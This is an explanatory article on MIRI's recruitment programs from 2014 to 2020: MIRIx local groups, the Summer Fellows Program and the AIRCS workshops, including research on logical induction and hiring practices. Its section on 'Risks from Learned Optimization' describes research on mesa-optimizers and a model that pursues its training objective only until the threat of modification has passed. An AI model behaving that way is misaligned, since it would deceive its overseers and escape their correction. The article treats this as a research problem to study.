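# MIRI's early recruitment programs: MIRIx groups, the Summer Fellows Program and the AIRCS workshops

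## What MIRI was recruiting for, and how a local MIRIx group worked

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that worked on AI alignment, the problem of building a very capable AI system that pursues the goals its makers intended. Between 2014 and 2020 it looked for researchers through three programs. MIRIx, launched in 2014, paid the expenses of independent local groups of mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers who wanted to study MIRI's research problems. The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) began in 2015 and brought mathematicians and computer scientists together for two to three weeks. AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of four- to five-day workshops, ran from 2018 to early 2020 and mainly sought programmers. MIRI ran MSFP and AIRCS with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that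 teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops.

No standard university course led to MIRI's subject, so MIRI had no pool of graduates trained in it to recruit from. In its review of 2014, MIRI recalled starting that year with a list of open problems, some progress on them, one full-time technical researcher and "very few people available to do the work". MIRI therefore wrote an overview of its research agenda and a reading guide for students, and looked for people who might use them.

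MIRI was recruiting people for agent foundations, which is mathematical research on what good reasoning and decision-making are for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Unlike a chess program, which can treat the board as separate from itself, such an agent has to predict a world containing the computer it runs on, and perhaps other programs that are predicting it. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) sorts the agenda's problems into high reliability, error tolerance (designs whose mistakes people can still correct) and value specification (how to tell a system what to want). The best-documented MIRIx groups worked on logical uncertainty, which came under high reliability.

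### Uncertainty about facts that are already settled

In his 2016 slides on logical induction, MIRI researcher Andrew Critch asked how likely it is that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7. After a minute's thought his answer is 10%, which is sensible for someone with ten digits to choose from and no reason to favour any of them. After a day it is 1%, and with unlimited time it is 0%, because √10 begins 3.162277660 and the tenth digit is a 0. Critch compares this with the roll of a ten-sided die, where the chance of a 7 stays at 10% however long anyone thinks. With √10, the reasoner's answer changes because they have done more computing, even though they have seen nothing new.

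Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow the first answer. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In logic, a true statement of arithmetic follows from any other true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. So, as *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of any true claim about the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory assumes a reasoner who has already drawn every consequence of everything they know. No computer will ever do that, and before 2016 nobody had a satisfactory account of what probabilities a computer should assign before it has worked out those consequences.

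This work required mathematical logic and a good deal of patience, but no laboratory or experience building AI systems, so a few friends with a whiteboard could plausibly take it on.

### MIRIx

On 29 May 2014 MIRI (2014) offered to fund anyone suitable who wanted to hold their own workshop on "Friendly AI", the older name for aligned AI. A workshop could be as simple as friends reading MIRI's papers together, eating snacks, scribbling on whiteboards and going out to dinner, or it could be several days' work on one problem. MIRI would sometimes send a research fellow to a group's first meeting to give tutorials, or have one join over Skype.

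The name "MIRIx" came from TEDx, the program of TED-style events that local organisers run themselves. A group in Los Angeles had been planning "mini-MIRI" workshops before the MIRIx program existed. One of its organisers, most likely Abram Demski, later recalled that MIRI asked them to drop the phrase because it implied that MIRI was running the events, and suggested "MIRIx" instead.

MIRI said on the program's web page that it wanted to get more people thinking about AI safety problems, and to find researchers to invite to its main workshops and researchers to hire. The money went on organisers' expenses, much of it apparently on food. According to its review of 2014, MIRI was also starting in early 2015 to pay especially productive participants for part-time remote research, and was inviting promising ones to its summer workshops. MIRI needed the volunteers' labour. It held only one research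 workshop of its own in 2014, so that its researchers had time to write up results and recruit, and it blamed a staff shortage for the slow growth of its research program that year.

### Four people in Waterloo

Sam Eisenstat, who studied pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, ran a MIRIx meeting there on 7 February 2015. Four people came. That night he wrote *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) for the mailing list of the local Less Wrong group. Less Wrong is a web forum about rationality and AI where several of MIRI's researchers also wrote.

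He had set three readings on assigning probabilities to logical statements: a 2012 post by Benja Fallenstein, a 2012 paper by Demski, and a 2014 paper by Paul Christiano called *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*. The group spent most of its time reading through Christiano's paper, stopping at anything that seemed interesting or confusing. They worked through the definition of Bregman divergence, a measure of how far one set of numbers is from another, until they understood why Christiano's rule for updating probabilities optimises it. A participant named Tobias noticed that one of Christiano's definitions resembled quantum logic, and persuaded Eisenstat that type theory, the formal system behind some proof-checking programming languages, might help with the whole problem.

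Eisenstat's own contribution was closest to research. He explained why probability assignments closely related to Fallenstein's are "dogmatic", meaning they give probability 0 or 1 to statements that nobody has proved or refuted. He conjectured that Fallenstein's original is dogmatic too. This is worse than ordinary overconfidence because, under Bayes' theorem, no later evidence can change a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

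The meeting worked well as a seminar and produced a couple of leads that somebody might have followed up, but it also showed that members needed more background. Christiano's paper drew on first-order logic, computability theory, two kinds of information theory and semidefinite programming. Eisenstat concluded that people most needed logic, because it came up throughout, and offered to lecture on it. A week later, his *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop* (Eisenstat, 2015) kept the same three papers and added four chapters of a standard textbook, *Computability and Logic*, for members who wanted to learn some logic. He was unsure whether this was too fast or too slow, and had a gentler book in reserve. After one meeting, the research group was already becoming partly a logic class. MIRI's grants could pay for dinner but did not provide a logic teacher, so at Waterloo the job fell to Eisenstat,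 the one member ready to do it.

### Los Angeles, and what came of it

The Los Angeles group is older than the MIRIx program. In *Southern California FAI Workshop*, Garrabrant (2014) invited anyone interested to a one-day meeting on 26 April 2014, a month before MIRI announced MIRIx. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the other hosts came from the city's Less Wrong meetup. He wrote that experience in mathematics was probably necessary but experience in AI was not. He also welcomed under-qualified people because he saw little risk that they would hold anyone back.

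Nine people came and worked from ten until five, and then MIRI bought them dinner. Garrabrant's *Summary of the first SoCal FAI Workshop* describes the idea that excited them most, which was to treat an assignment of probabilities to sentences as a point in space, with one coordinate for each sentence. The coherent assignments, those that respect the logical relations between the sentences, form a flat surface in that space. An incoherent assignment could then be repaired by moving it to the nearest point on the surface.

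He spent most of the next day writing this up before he saw that it fails. If logic requires that exactly one of three statements is true, their probabilities must sum to 1. The nearest point on the surface to the incoherent assignment (1, 1, 0) is (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), which gives the third statement a negative probability. A reader suggested restricting the surface to values between 0 and 1, but Garrabrant replied that he wanted to reach the answer by a series of small local corrections and could not see how to do that under the restriction. One participant with little mathematical background planned to come again, despite reporting that the others took no breaks and were "a little bit frightening".

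Later that year, the Los Angeles group took up a better problem, the "Benford test". Garrabrant writes in his *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that he proposed it soon after visiting MIRI with Demski in August 2014. The test concerns a sequence of numbers so large that nobody will ever compute their leading digits. By Benford's law, a regularity found in many collections of numbers, about 30.1% of them should begin with a 1 (the exact figure is the base-10 logarithm of 2). A reasoner with limited time, asked about one such number after another, should therefore settle on a 30.1% probability that each begins with a 1. The algorithm has to find this figure without having it programmed in, and has to do the same for any other sequence of statements whose truth values no quick method of checking can distinguish from flips of a biased coin.

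For six months the group found nothing that passed. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that did, though he thought it was "really hacky and ugly", and he asked MIRI for a summer job to write it up. MIRI made him a contractor instead. The resulting paper, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015), has six authors, including Demski. When Evan Lloyd, another author, presented it at a conference in 2016, MIRI (2016) described him as representing MIRIxLosAngeles.

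The larger result came after MIRI hired Garrabrant full-time in December 2015. By then he had one method that passed the Benford test and another whose probabilities became logically consistent in the limit, and he wanted a single method that did both. Walking to work in February 2016, he saw that both were cases of one requirement. Each probability can be treated as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. If the price stays at 20 cents for a sequence of statements, 30% of which are true, a gambler can buy every time and grow rich. If a statement and its negation together cost 90 cents, the gambler can buy both and be certain to receive a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues built their theory on prices that no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can exploit for unlimited profit, and gave an algorithm that produces such prices. They called the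 algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because it uses resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run. Within MIRI, the result was still a great success, and Critch had not expected anyone to solve the problem this way for at least a decade.

The MIRIx group gave Garrabrant people to think with, and the Benford test, which he had proposed as a project for them, became half of what logical induction had to achieve. But he had been discussing the subject with Demski since December 2013, before MIRI provided any money. They knew each other from a local meetup, and by luck Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the same question. MIRIx probably did bring Garrabrant to MIRI sooner. He says that when the group began he had never contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop, and within four months he was in its Berkeley office.

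Both Los Angeles founders and the Waterloo organiser later joined MIRI's staff. Demski was a paid research associate in 2015, and MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* announced that he had accepted a research fellowship, starting after his doctorate. MIRI (2017) announced that Eisenstat had joined from Google in April 2017. He had already refuted two versions of a conjecture by Garrabrant about counterfactual reasoning. MIRIx plainly did not discover Demski, who had been to a MIRI workshop before the Los Angeles group first met and whose 2012 paper was on the Waterloo reading list. Eisenstat had also learned the subject elsewhere, since he was explaining the flaws in other people's work by the time of the Waterloo meeting. The three hires therefore do not show that MIRIx discovered three researchers for the cost of some dinners.

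### The field guide of 2019

MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* (2019), written after five years of sponsoring local groups, describes what MIRI's researchers thought made a group succeed. It compares the alignment problem to a solid iron cube one metre on a side. The cube weighs about 16,000 pounds, and 150 people would be strong enough to lift it, but only about ten can get their hands on it at once. Local groups were meant to let more people work on the problem without waiting for MIRI's direction.

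Under the instructions, a founder should first find one or two partners, "not three+", and try doing research with them a few times before inviting anyone else. A larger founding group tends to get stuck on what to study and when to meet, and a schedule that keeps moving to suit everyone wears people out. Once the core group works well together, it holds a bigger meeting with three to six newcomers and elects a president, who may do little but has the authority to choose when the group can't decide. The researchers think people underspend on food and should ask what a 15% improvement in everyone's thinking would be worth.

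A meeting then runs as a loop:

1. Everyone lists questions, topics and confusions where the whole room can see them.
2. People propose topics they are excited about, and the meeting splits into small groups around them.
3. The groups talk for 45 minutes.
4. Everyone comes back together for a few minutes to report.
5. After a break of five or ten minutes, new questions go on the board and the cycle starts again.

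The list can end up empty, or full of questions that people think others in the field want answered. For an empty list, the guide suggests a half-joking exercise in which someone announces that they must know how to solve the whole problem, then explains the solution until they get stuck. If groups stay too large, most people only listen. Discussion during the 45 minutes can become vague, so members should keep restating their claims until each is definitely true or false, and look for the simplest case that still confuses them. Without a fixed time to regroup, nobody hears what the others found, and a day without planned breaks is likely to turn out like the first Los Angeles meeting.

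The procedure reflects the view of MIRI's researchers that people should "optimize for your own understanding", starting from what they cannot do and turning to papers when they need them to answer a question. The researchers argue that there is always more to read and no way of knowing in advance how much is enough, so people who plan to study first can keep putting off contributing. Someone working through their own confusion can quickly tell whether they have resolved it. MIRI also did not want a hundred bright people making the same assumptions. It advised that under half of a group's meetings, and ideally under a third, should centre on existing material.

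The Waterloo group doesn't fit this advice neatly. Its members started with papers, which the guide warns against, but they struggled because they didn't know enough logic, and it is hard to turn a confusion into a precise claim without it. The organiser of an AI safety meetup in Paris described something similar in a comment on the guide. He had planned an evening on a method for training AI from human preferences, but none of his well-qualified guests could explain the basic set-up behind it. The discussion became lively when he dropped the topic and asked what they would do if they were the last alignment researcher on Earth. That supports MIRI's point about curiosity, though the guests presumably learned nothing more about the method. Another commenter, a full-time alignment researcher, liked the advice for beginners who are afraid to start, but thought that curiosity alone was not enough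 and that there were ways to check whether an idea was promising for alignment.

The guide recommends that in any five minutes of conversation, mostly two people should talk. One, the "transmitter", tries to convey a half-formed idea, and the other, the "receiver", tries to understand it by restating it in other words, writing it out formally, or asking questions that separate two possible readings. The rest of the room listens for misunderstandings and supplies less than a tenth of the words. A speaker who tries to explain an idea so that four or five listeners can all follow usually serves each of them worse. Receivers go wrong when they attack an idea before it has been fully explained, or when they nod along. Once there is a firm proposal, they should try hard to break it. In Los Angeles in 2014, a receiver who did this by asking for the smallest possible example might have found the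 minus one third that same afternoon and saved Garrabrant a day of writing.

MIRI's researchers had moved a long way from Garrabrant's open invitation in their advice on membership. They tell groups to distinguish people who may attend a meeting from members, and to let a named person decide who becomes a member without giving reasons. They concede that turning somebody away is awkward, but consider it less awkward than wrecking the group out of shyness. They suggest interviews or several recommendations, partly because a formal process feels fairer to those it excludes. The guide hardly covers the risk that a founder who goes by instinct will pick people much like the founder, which seems a real drawback for a program meant to widen the supply of researchers. MIRI's researchers called their models of group life "half-baked" and did not compare groups that followed such rules with groups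 that did not.

### How active the groups were

In early 2015 MIRI counted 14 active groups and about 85 people who had attended at least one workshop, or roughly six people per group. According to its review of the year, MIRI sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015. If the number of groups held steady, each averaged between two and three sponsored events that year. The field guide later recommended meeting at least monthly. The Los Angeles group had planned to meet every month, and if it did, the others averaged fewer than two events. Some groups may have also met without asking MIRI for money.

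Not every event was for newcomers. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre that studied risks to humanity's survival, hosted a MIRIx workshop whose participants, according to FHI, included Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Paul Christiano.

When the field guide came out in 2019, MIRI reported that several groups had been "ramping up their activity" and named three. The Irvine, California, group was just starting, the Seattle group was small and restarting, and the Vancouver group was looking for more people. The program's page, which MIRI left online after closing MIRIx in 2024, lists 15 groups from Canberra to Zagreb, including Seattle and Vancouver but not Waterloo or Irvine. The contact for Los Angeles is Alex Mennen, who told Garrabrant in 2014 that "Mini-MIRI" was the wrong name. Each entry gives a place and one or two names, but not when the group last met.

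## Training mathematicians: the MIRI Summer Fellows Program

MIRIx groups relied on what local people could teach. At Waterloo, Eisenstat taught the other members logic. The Summer Fellows Program instead had students travel to their teachers.

In 2015 CFAR invited applications to the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week program it would run for MIRI that July to improve people's ability to do technical research on alignment. Accepted applicants could attend for free, and anyone in exceptional financial need could get help with travel. The organisers looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites. They expected participants with different strengths to teach each other, and planned to split the group when participants' levels differed too much.

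### Planned in a hurry

The organisers would go ahead only if they found at least 14 good participants. They admitted that the program was a last-minute idea and that they had considered waiting a year. One reader of the announcement objected that most people would already have made their summer plans, and another suspected that the best candidates were the most likely to have other plans. The organisers replied that the number and quality of applications were both good, and soon confirmed that the program would run.

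That settled whether they could fill the places, but nobody can count the strong candidates who never applied. One of them commented on *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2018) that he would have been interested if the dates had not clashed with three major AI conferences. The organisers promised to check the conference calendar next time.

They hurried in 2015 because AI risk had become a respectable subject, and they thought they could attract mathematicians who would have been harder to interest a year earlier. Malo Bourgon (2016), in his review of 2015 for MIRI, linked the growing interest to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and to a conference organised that January by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology.

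CFAR wanted to improve participants as far as possible in four skills. It repeated that aim in 2018, when the list was:

1. Applied rationality, meaning the techniques CFAR taught at its ordinary workshops and some more advanced ones.
2. Clear reasoning about the foundations of AI and other philosophically tricky problems, such as what people can infer from the fact that they exist to observe anything.
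3. Forecasting how AI will develop and what efforts to align it might achieve.
4. Technical alignment research, with crash courses in logical uncertainty, decision theory and reflection (how a system reasons about itself).

Only the fourth is mathematics in the usual sense.

### Sixteen days in 2016

The next program began on 19 June 2016 and lasted 16 days. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) called it "smaller and more focused". Its 14 participants included undergraduates, startup founders and assistant professors, and MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes how they spent their time.

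The fellows started with a four-day CFAR retreat, followed by a day's rest. CFAR's material was meant to help people notice their biases and stop glossing over their confusions. It arguably made sense to teach this first, because agent foundations has no experiments to rule out bad ideas. Researchers have to catch them by thinking, as Garrabrant did with his minus one third.

Participants then took a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda to learn what the open problems were. After that, they spent three days working together on research topics, much as they would have at one of MIRI's research workshops, and took another day off. MIRI also wanted its staff and potential collaborators to get to know each other, and both sides probably learned more from working together for three days than they would have from an interview.

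Over the last three days, participants practised forecasting in the style of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has people put probabilities on specific events so that they can later check how well they did. They also had one-on-one conversations with MIRI researchers, planned future research and collaborations, and discussed "security mindset", the habit of assuming that a system will fail in some way its designer has not thought of.

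Four of the program's 12 working days went to CFAR's retreat and five to MIRI's agenda and joint research, so participants got less than two full weeks of mathematics. But MIRI described the main purpose as developing problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions, along with a crash course in its projects, and treated finding future staff as a secondary benefit.

The fixed timetable may have helped. That summer MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute also held a 22-day colloquium for established researchers. More than 50 people visited, but only about 15 were there on a typical day. Attendees liked it but thought it needed more structure, and MIRI decided to make such events shorter and more focused.

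### The hires from 2015

By 2016 MIRI credited the first program with bringing in one full-time and two part-time researchers, whom it did not name. Bourgon wrote that the program and six summer workshops had together led to job offers for two "extremely promising attendees", Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász, who planned to join later.

Garrabrant may therefore be the full-time hire. If so, MIRI didn't discover him through the program, since he had already asked it for a summer job that spring. Three weeks together could still have persuaded MIRI to offer him a permanent position, or him to take one.

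### Getting in

The program became much harder to get into. MIRI (2018) counted 50 applications for 20 places in 2017, and more than 170 for 30 places in 2018. If the program filled every place, the acceptance rate fell from 40% to under 18%. The 2018 rate may have been lower for outsiders, because the organisers had announced 20 to 24 participants and MIRI's six research interns also attended. If the interns took six of the 30 places, 24 were left for the applicants, or about 14%.

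The 2018 program ran for 18 days, and MIRI found it more mathematical than the 2017 program. MIRI also thought that participants had got further into alignment problems and started more lasting collaborations than in earlier years, but gave no figures. By then MIRI and CFAR were inviting engineers to the separate, shorter AIRCS workshops, which probably left the summer program freer to concentrate on mathematics.

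In 2019 the program moved to Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco, for two weeks in August. MIRI's *MSFP 2019 participant application* asked for a technical background and an example of a time the applicant had been wrong. Applicants also had to explain "embedded agency", MIRI's newer name for the central difficulty of agent foundations, as they would to a bright middle schooler. Finally, they had to describe a technical claim they disagreed with, and the suggested sources included MIRI's own Eliezer Yudkowsky and Garrabrant.

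Two questions were puzzles. In one, a bag contains two smaller bags, one with two red marbles and the other with one red and three blue. The applicant picks a small bag, draws a marble from it and sees that it is red. How likely is a second marble from the same bag to be red? The answer is 4/5. The first marble drawn is always red if it comes from the all-red bag, but only a quarter of the time if it comes from the mixed bag, so the all-red bag is four times as likely. The second marble can be red only if the applicant picked the all-red bag. The tempting answer of 2/3 comes from noticing that two of the three red marbles are in that bag.

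The other puzzle supposes an infinite universe in which infinitely many beings flip coins. Infinitely many see heads, infinitely many see tails, and infinitely many see the coin land on its side. This doesn't make the chance of landing on its side 1/3, because infinite totals don't determine what proportion of flips has each result. By the same reasoning, someone could split heads into two kinds, according to which way the head faces, and "prove" that the chance is 1/4.

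Neither puzzle requires university mathematics. They test whether an applicant can find the flaw in a plausible argument, which is closer to the second skill on CFAR's list than to the fourth. MIRI followed up with one or two Skype interviews when it wanted to know more about an applicant.

### A day to write

In 2018 and 2019 everyone at the program got a day to write posts for the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research built by the Less Wrong team. The aim, according to Pace's *Announcement* (2019), was to practise taking part in a forum "as a research strategy". *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) lists 28 posts from 10 July 2018. *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup 1* (Pace, 2019) counts 34 from 22 August 2019, although Pace's later collection, *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019), has 32. Less Wrong normally got five or six posts a day. Pace knew that nobody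 could read so many at once, so he planned to repost a few at a time over the following weeks.

People other than the fellows wrote some of these posts. In 2018 Garrabrant and Demski, both on MIRI's staff, wrote one each. Linda Linsefors wrote three, and Evan Hubinger and Alex Mennen wrote one each. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI 2018) lists all three among MIRI's participants at a workshop for interns that August. People other than the fellows therefore wrote at least seven of the 28 posts; the exact number is unclear because several authors used pseudonyms. In 2019 at least four of the 32 posts came from people whom MIRI counted as staff or interns, and Pace wrote another with the researcher Carl Shulman.

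John Wentworth, who was not on MIRI's list of staff and interns, wrote four posts that day. One concerned logical induction, for which Garrabrant and colleagues had obtained unexploitable prices by simulating a market of traders. Wentworth proved a converse, that for any logical inductor, some market of traders produces exactly the same prices. Theorists can therefore think of any logical inductor as a market, even if it was built by a method that involves no traders.

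Donald Hobson worked on logical counterfactuals, the question of what would follow if a settled mathematical fact were false. An agent that can read its own program faces this question when it considers an action that the program will not take. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the agent learns nothing useful from a false assumption. One possible solution is to trust the consequences that have short proofs. The Garrabrant conjecture that Eisenstat had refuted was also about proof length, and Bourgon reported that MIRI had tried and rejected several such approaches, though it kept thinking about the idea.

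Hobson's plan used something similar to proof length. He treated each statement as a point on a graph, with paths between statements that are provably equivalent. For example, "P and Q" is connected to "Q and P", while statements that nobody can prove equivalent lie in separate pieces of the graph. Proving a theorem then means walking from one point to another through what he called an infinite maze. When a reader asked what the graphs were for, Hobson replied that they would be useful if he could show how to get counterfactuals out of them. He hadn't finished doing that in the day he spent writing.

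Daniel Kokotajlo's "The Commitment Races problem" is about agents that gain by binding themselves before their rivals do. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other no sensible choice but to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to do this first, and has a reason to act before thinking it through. If both throw away the wheel, they crash. More intelligence doesn't obviously help, because a rival can commit rashly while an agent is still working out what to commit to.

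Forum readers liked this post best. In Pace's collection, Kokotajlo wrote the two highest-scoring posts from 2019, whereas MIRI's own researchers, Garrabrant and Demski, wrote the two highest-scoring from 2018. Votes measure interest more than correctness, but they suggest that visitors to the program could write posts that others in the field wanted to read.

### *Risks from Learned Optimization*

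The best-known work connected with the program is probably *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which appeared a year after the 2018 session. The paper is about what happens when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on some objective. The objective of such a model, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, may differ from the one the programmers trained it on.

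The paper gives the example of an agent trained to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its behaviour in training doesn't show which. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door. The paper uses the term "inner alignment problem" for the task of making the model's objective match the training objective. It also considers a worse possibility, in which a model understands the training objective but pursues it only until the threat of modification has passed.

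Hubinger traced this work to the summer program in a 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*. He attended the program while he was a programming intern at MIRI. People there were discussing what they then called "optimization daemons", and he and some other participants "tried to dig into this problem" and wrote the paper. He didn't give the year, but he, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Garrabrant, four of the five authors, all posted on the writing day in July 2018. An anonymous post from the same day is about when misaligned "subagents" can arise in classifiers, which is close to the paper's subject. On the paper's front page, Hubinger and colleagues thank 13 people by name and credit MIRI's support, but don't mention the program.

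In its review of 2018, MIRI cited the forthcoming paper as the main sign of progress on "subsystem alignment", one part of its agenda, but Garrabrant, a co-author, rated that year's published progress there as "weak-to-modest".

MIRI met Hubinger at a conference, not through the program, and he was already at MIRI when he took part. He had been doing functional programming and type theory, and by his account the program gave him the problem he went on to work on. The paper brought him into contact with Christiano, then at OpenAI, who invited him to apply for an internship there. He returned to MIRI afterwards as a researcher. By then he was working on how to align systems built with current machine learning, an approach that many of his colleagues at MIRI thought unlikely to succeed.

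## Recruiting programmers: the AIRCS workshops

Hubinger's experience of functional programming was close to what MIRI most wanted by 2018. At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire around ten new research staff in two years, mostly software engineers (MIRI 2017), and AIRCS became its main way of finding them. Mathematicians and physicists also attended the workshops, but MIRI was recruiting largely for a new, engineering-heavy line of research it had begun that year, and only partly for agent foundations.

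### Why MIRI wanted programmers

Until then, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician who shared its taste in problems. The 2017 research directions involved building software to test the researchers' intuitions. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that good engineers from many backgrounds could help with that, and that MIRI could be somewhat less strict about taste. He wanted people as able as a high-end Google programmer, but they didn't need a doctorate, research experience or a background in machine learning.

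The purpose was still what Soares called "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity. At ten he was puzzled about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, as the best mathematicians of 1700 would have been. By twenty he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out, and was no longer puzzled. He thought that ideas like "optimization" were still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700.

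MIRI published little about the content of the new work, but Soares described its themes. The most ambitious was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers slightly to reduce error. Gradient descent works on a huge range of tasks, but it produces systems whose workings people can't easily read. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable but transparent from the start, even if it was less efficient. It also wanted to learn which parts of thinking a programmer could make transparent, and to experiment on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a program. Soares did not expect any of this work to be able to classify images, such as pictures of cats, in the near future.

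MIRI's researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a functional programming language. Haskell programs consist mainly of functions that, like those in mathematics, always give the same output for the same input. Each function has a type, which specifies the kinds of input and output it has, and the compiler rejects a program whose types don't fit together. Some related languages have "dependent types", which can be much more specific. A programmer can declare that a function takes a list of *n* items and returns a list of *n* items, and the compiler will then reject a version that drops an item. MIRI (2019) told potential applicants that experience with both functional programming and dependent types was useful. Soares listed the clear feedback from such checks as one of the job's attractions.

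In 2017 MIRI had asked particularly for engineers with machine-learning experience. A year later it was seeking functional programmers, whose mix of theory and hands-on engineering seemed to suit the new work, and it thought it could hire many of them (MIRI 2018). It had also spent the summer of 2017 training software engineers to become research engineers, which led to one hire, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018). Few people with good jobs can give up a summer, but a workshop took less than a week.

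Hiring was still harder than MIRI had expected. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who spent about half his time on recruitment and outreach, had predicted around ten engineering hires in the year from November 2018. MIRI made about five. He said he had become pickier because small differences in skill seemed to produce large differences in output. The abstractions MIRI used made some programmers more productive and slowed down those who had trouble learning them. MIRI also had few managers, so engineers had to understand the whole project well enough to decide for themselves what to do next. Shlegeris thought that with more management, MIRI might have been able to hire excellent engineers who didn't meet these requirements. He had also come to prefer getting to know people through internships or trials before offering them full-time jobs.

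### Four and a half days in Bodega Bay

CFAR had run a similar workshop once before, "CFAR for ML", in September 2016 with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. It consisted of most of a standard CFAR workshop, with an extra day of discussion about alignment at the end. MIRI did not co-run it, and it was not part of the AIRCS series, although at least one attendee later mistook the two for the same program.

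The first AIRCS workshop took place in February 2018. MIRI counted eight workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019, and planned ten for 2020. Each had about 15 to 20 participants, compared with 23 at the 2016 event, and the smaller groups left more time for one-to-one conversation. The workshops were open only to people whom Shlegeris judged "probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar", and Soares called this judgement arbitrary.

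MIRI paid all expenses, including flights from anywhere in the world. Its web page *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* described the venue as a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, half an hour's walk from the Pacific. Participants met at MIRI's office in Berkeley and travelled two hours to the house, where most shared bedrooms. They spent the days on talks, classes and walks, and the evenings on games, a night hike or more debate.

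According to CFAR (2019), half the curriculum was about reasoning and half about alignment. CFAR was putting about a third of its staff time into the workshops. It had designed them mainly to benefit MIRI's research, but participants also heard about other approaches, such as Paul Christiano's scheme for building capable AI in stages. At each stage, a person working with many copies of an AI assistant solves harder problems than either could alone, and a new assistant learns to imitate the result. CFAR and MIRI hoped that some participants would go on to work for other alignment groups, and some did.

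The reasoning classes included double crux, a method in which two people who disagree look for a claim that both their views depend on. Each would change their mind about the main question if they changed their mind about that claim. The workshops also included circling, in which people sit in a group and try to describe what they are feeling and noticing at that moment, including their reactions to each other.

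The AIRCS workshops taught programmers Circling alongside material on AI. Anna Salamon, CFAR's president and a member of MIRI's board, thought that taking the prospect of superhuman AI seriously could disorient people more than losing a childhood religion. She had met people who no longer knew whether they were allowed to spend money on themselves, or who went to the beach with friends and found that the conversation sounded like meaningless noises. She thought people could get over these confusions. Many participants came to several workshops, with months of ordinary life in between to digest what they had heard.

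In the question-and-answer thread *We run the Center for Applied Rationality AMA happening now*, an instructor also described a mistake that was very common at AIRCS and rare at CFAR's other workshops. It had something to do with failing to see that words can refer to things at different levels of abstraction, but the instructor didn't yet have a good explanation for it.

A critic on Less Wrong argued that teaching AI safety alongside rationality would pull participants away from reality, because AI safety gives people no quick way of finding out that they are wrong. A defender replied that questions about what intelligence is sometimes give usable feedback, and that working on them had improved the rationality classes. The critic's worry seems reasonable for forecasts of superhuman AI, which nobody could check at a four-day workshop. It applies less to technical questions, where a proof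 or a program can fail immediately.

### One candidate's route through the process

Arthur Milchior, a logician, wrote a long, frank review of the workshop and MIRI's application process. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) linked to the review and to the replies from MIRI and CFAR staff.

Milchior had been a postdoctoral researcher working mostly on logic and automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines. In February 2019 he saw a post in which Shlegeris encouraged software engineers in the effective altruism movement to apply to MIRI if they could imagine wanting to work there. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Milchior was only loosely involved in the movement and wasn't exactly a software engineer, but he applied and became a candidate for an internship.

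He first took an online quiz from Triplebyte, a company that screens programmers, and found it extremely easy. Then he had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. The first covered his background and his reasons for applying. He said that he had only skimmed MIRI's writing and wasn't convinced that the risk was serious, and he expected to hear no more. The second call covered programming and theory and included a short exercise, and he got some answers wrong. When asked to design a data structure, he knew how fast his solution would run but couldn't prove it, and saw afterwards that the proof was easy.

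MIRI then invited Milchior to AIRCS and gave him a two-day programming task, paying him for 14 hours. He earned more in two hours than a French doctoral student earns in a day. He had never heard of an employer paying candidates for a test. Shlegeris replied that paying candidates was good practice, and that the rate was below what a contractor in the San Francisco area would charge.

Milchior didn't understand why MIRI would invite him to California before it knew whether he had passed. Shlegeris had thought it very likely that Milchior would do well on the task, and Milchior did. But Shlegeris's best guess was that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI right away, and he thought inviting a clever programmer to the workshop was a gamble worth taking. Half a week after the workshop ended, Shlegeris told Milchior that MIRI did not want to go further for the moment.

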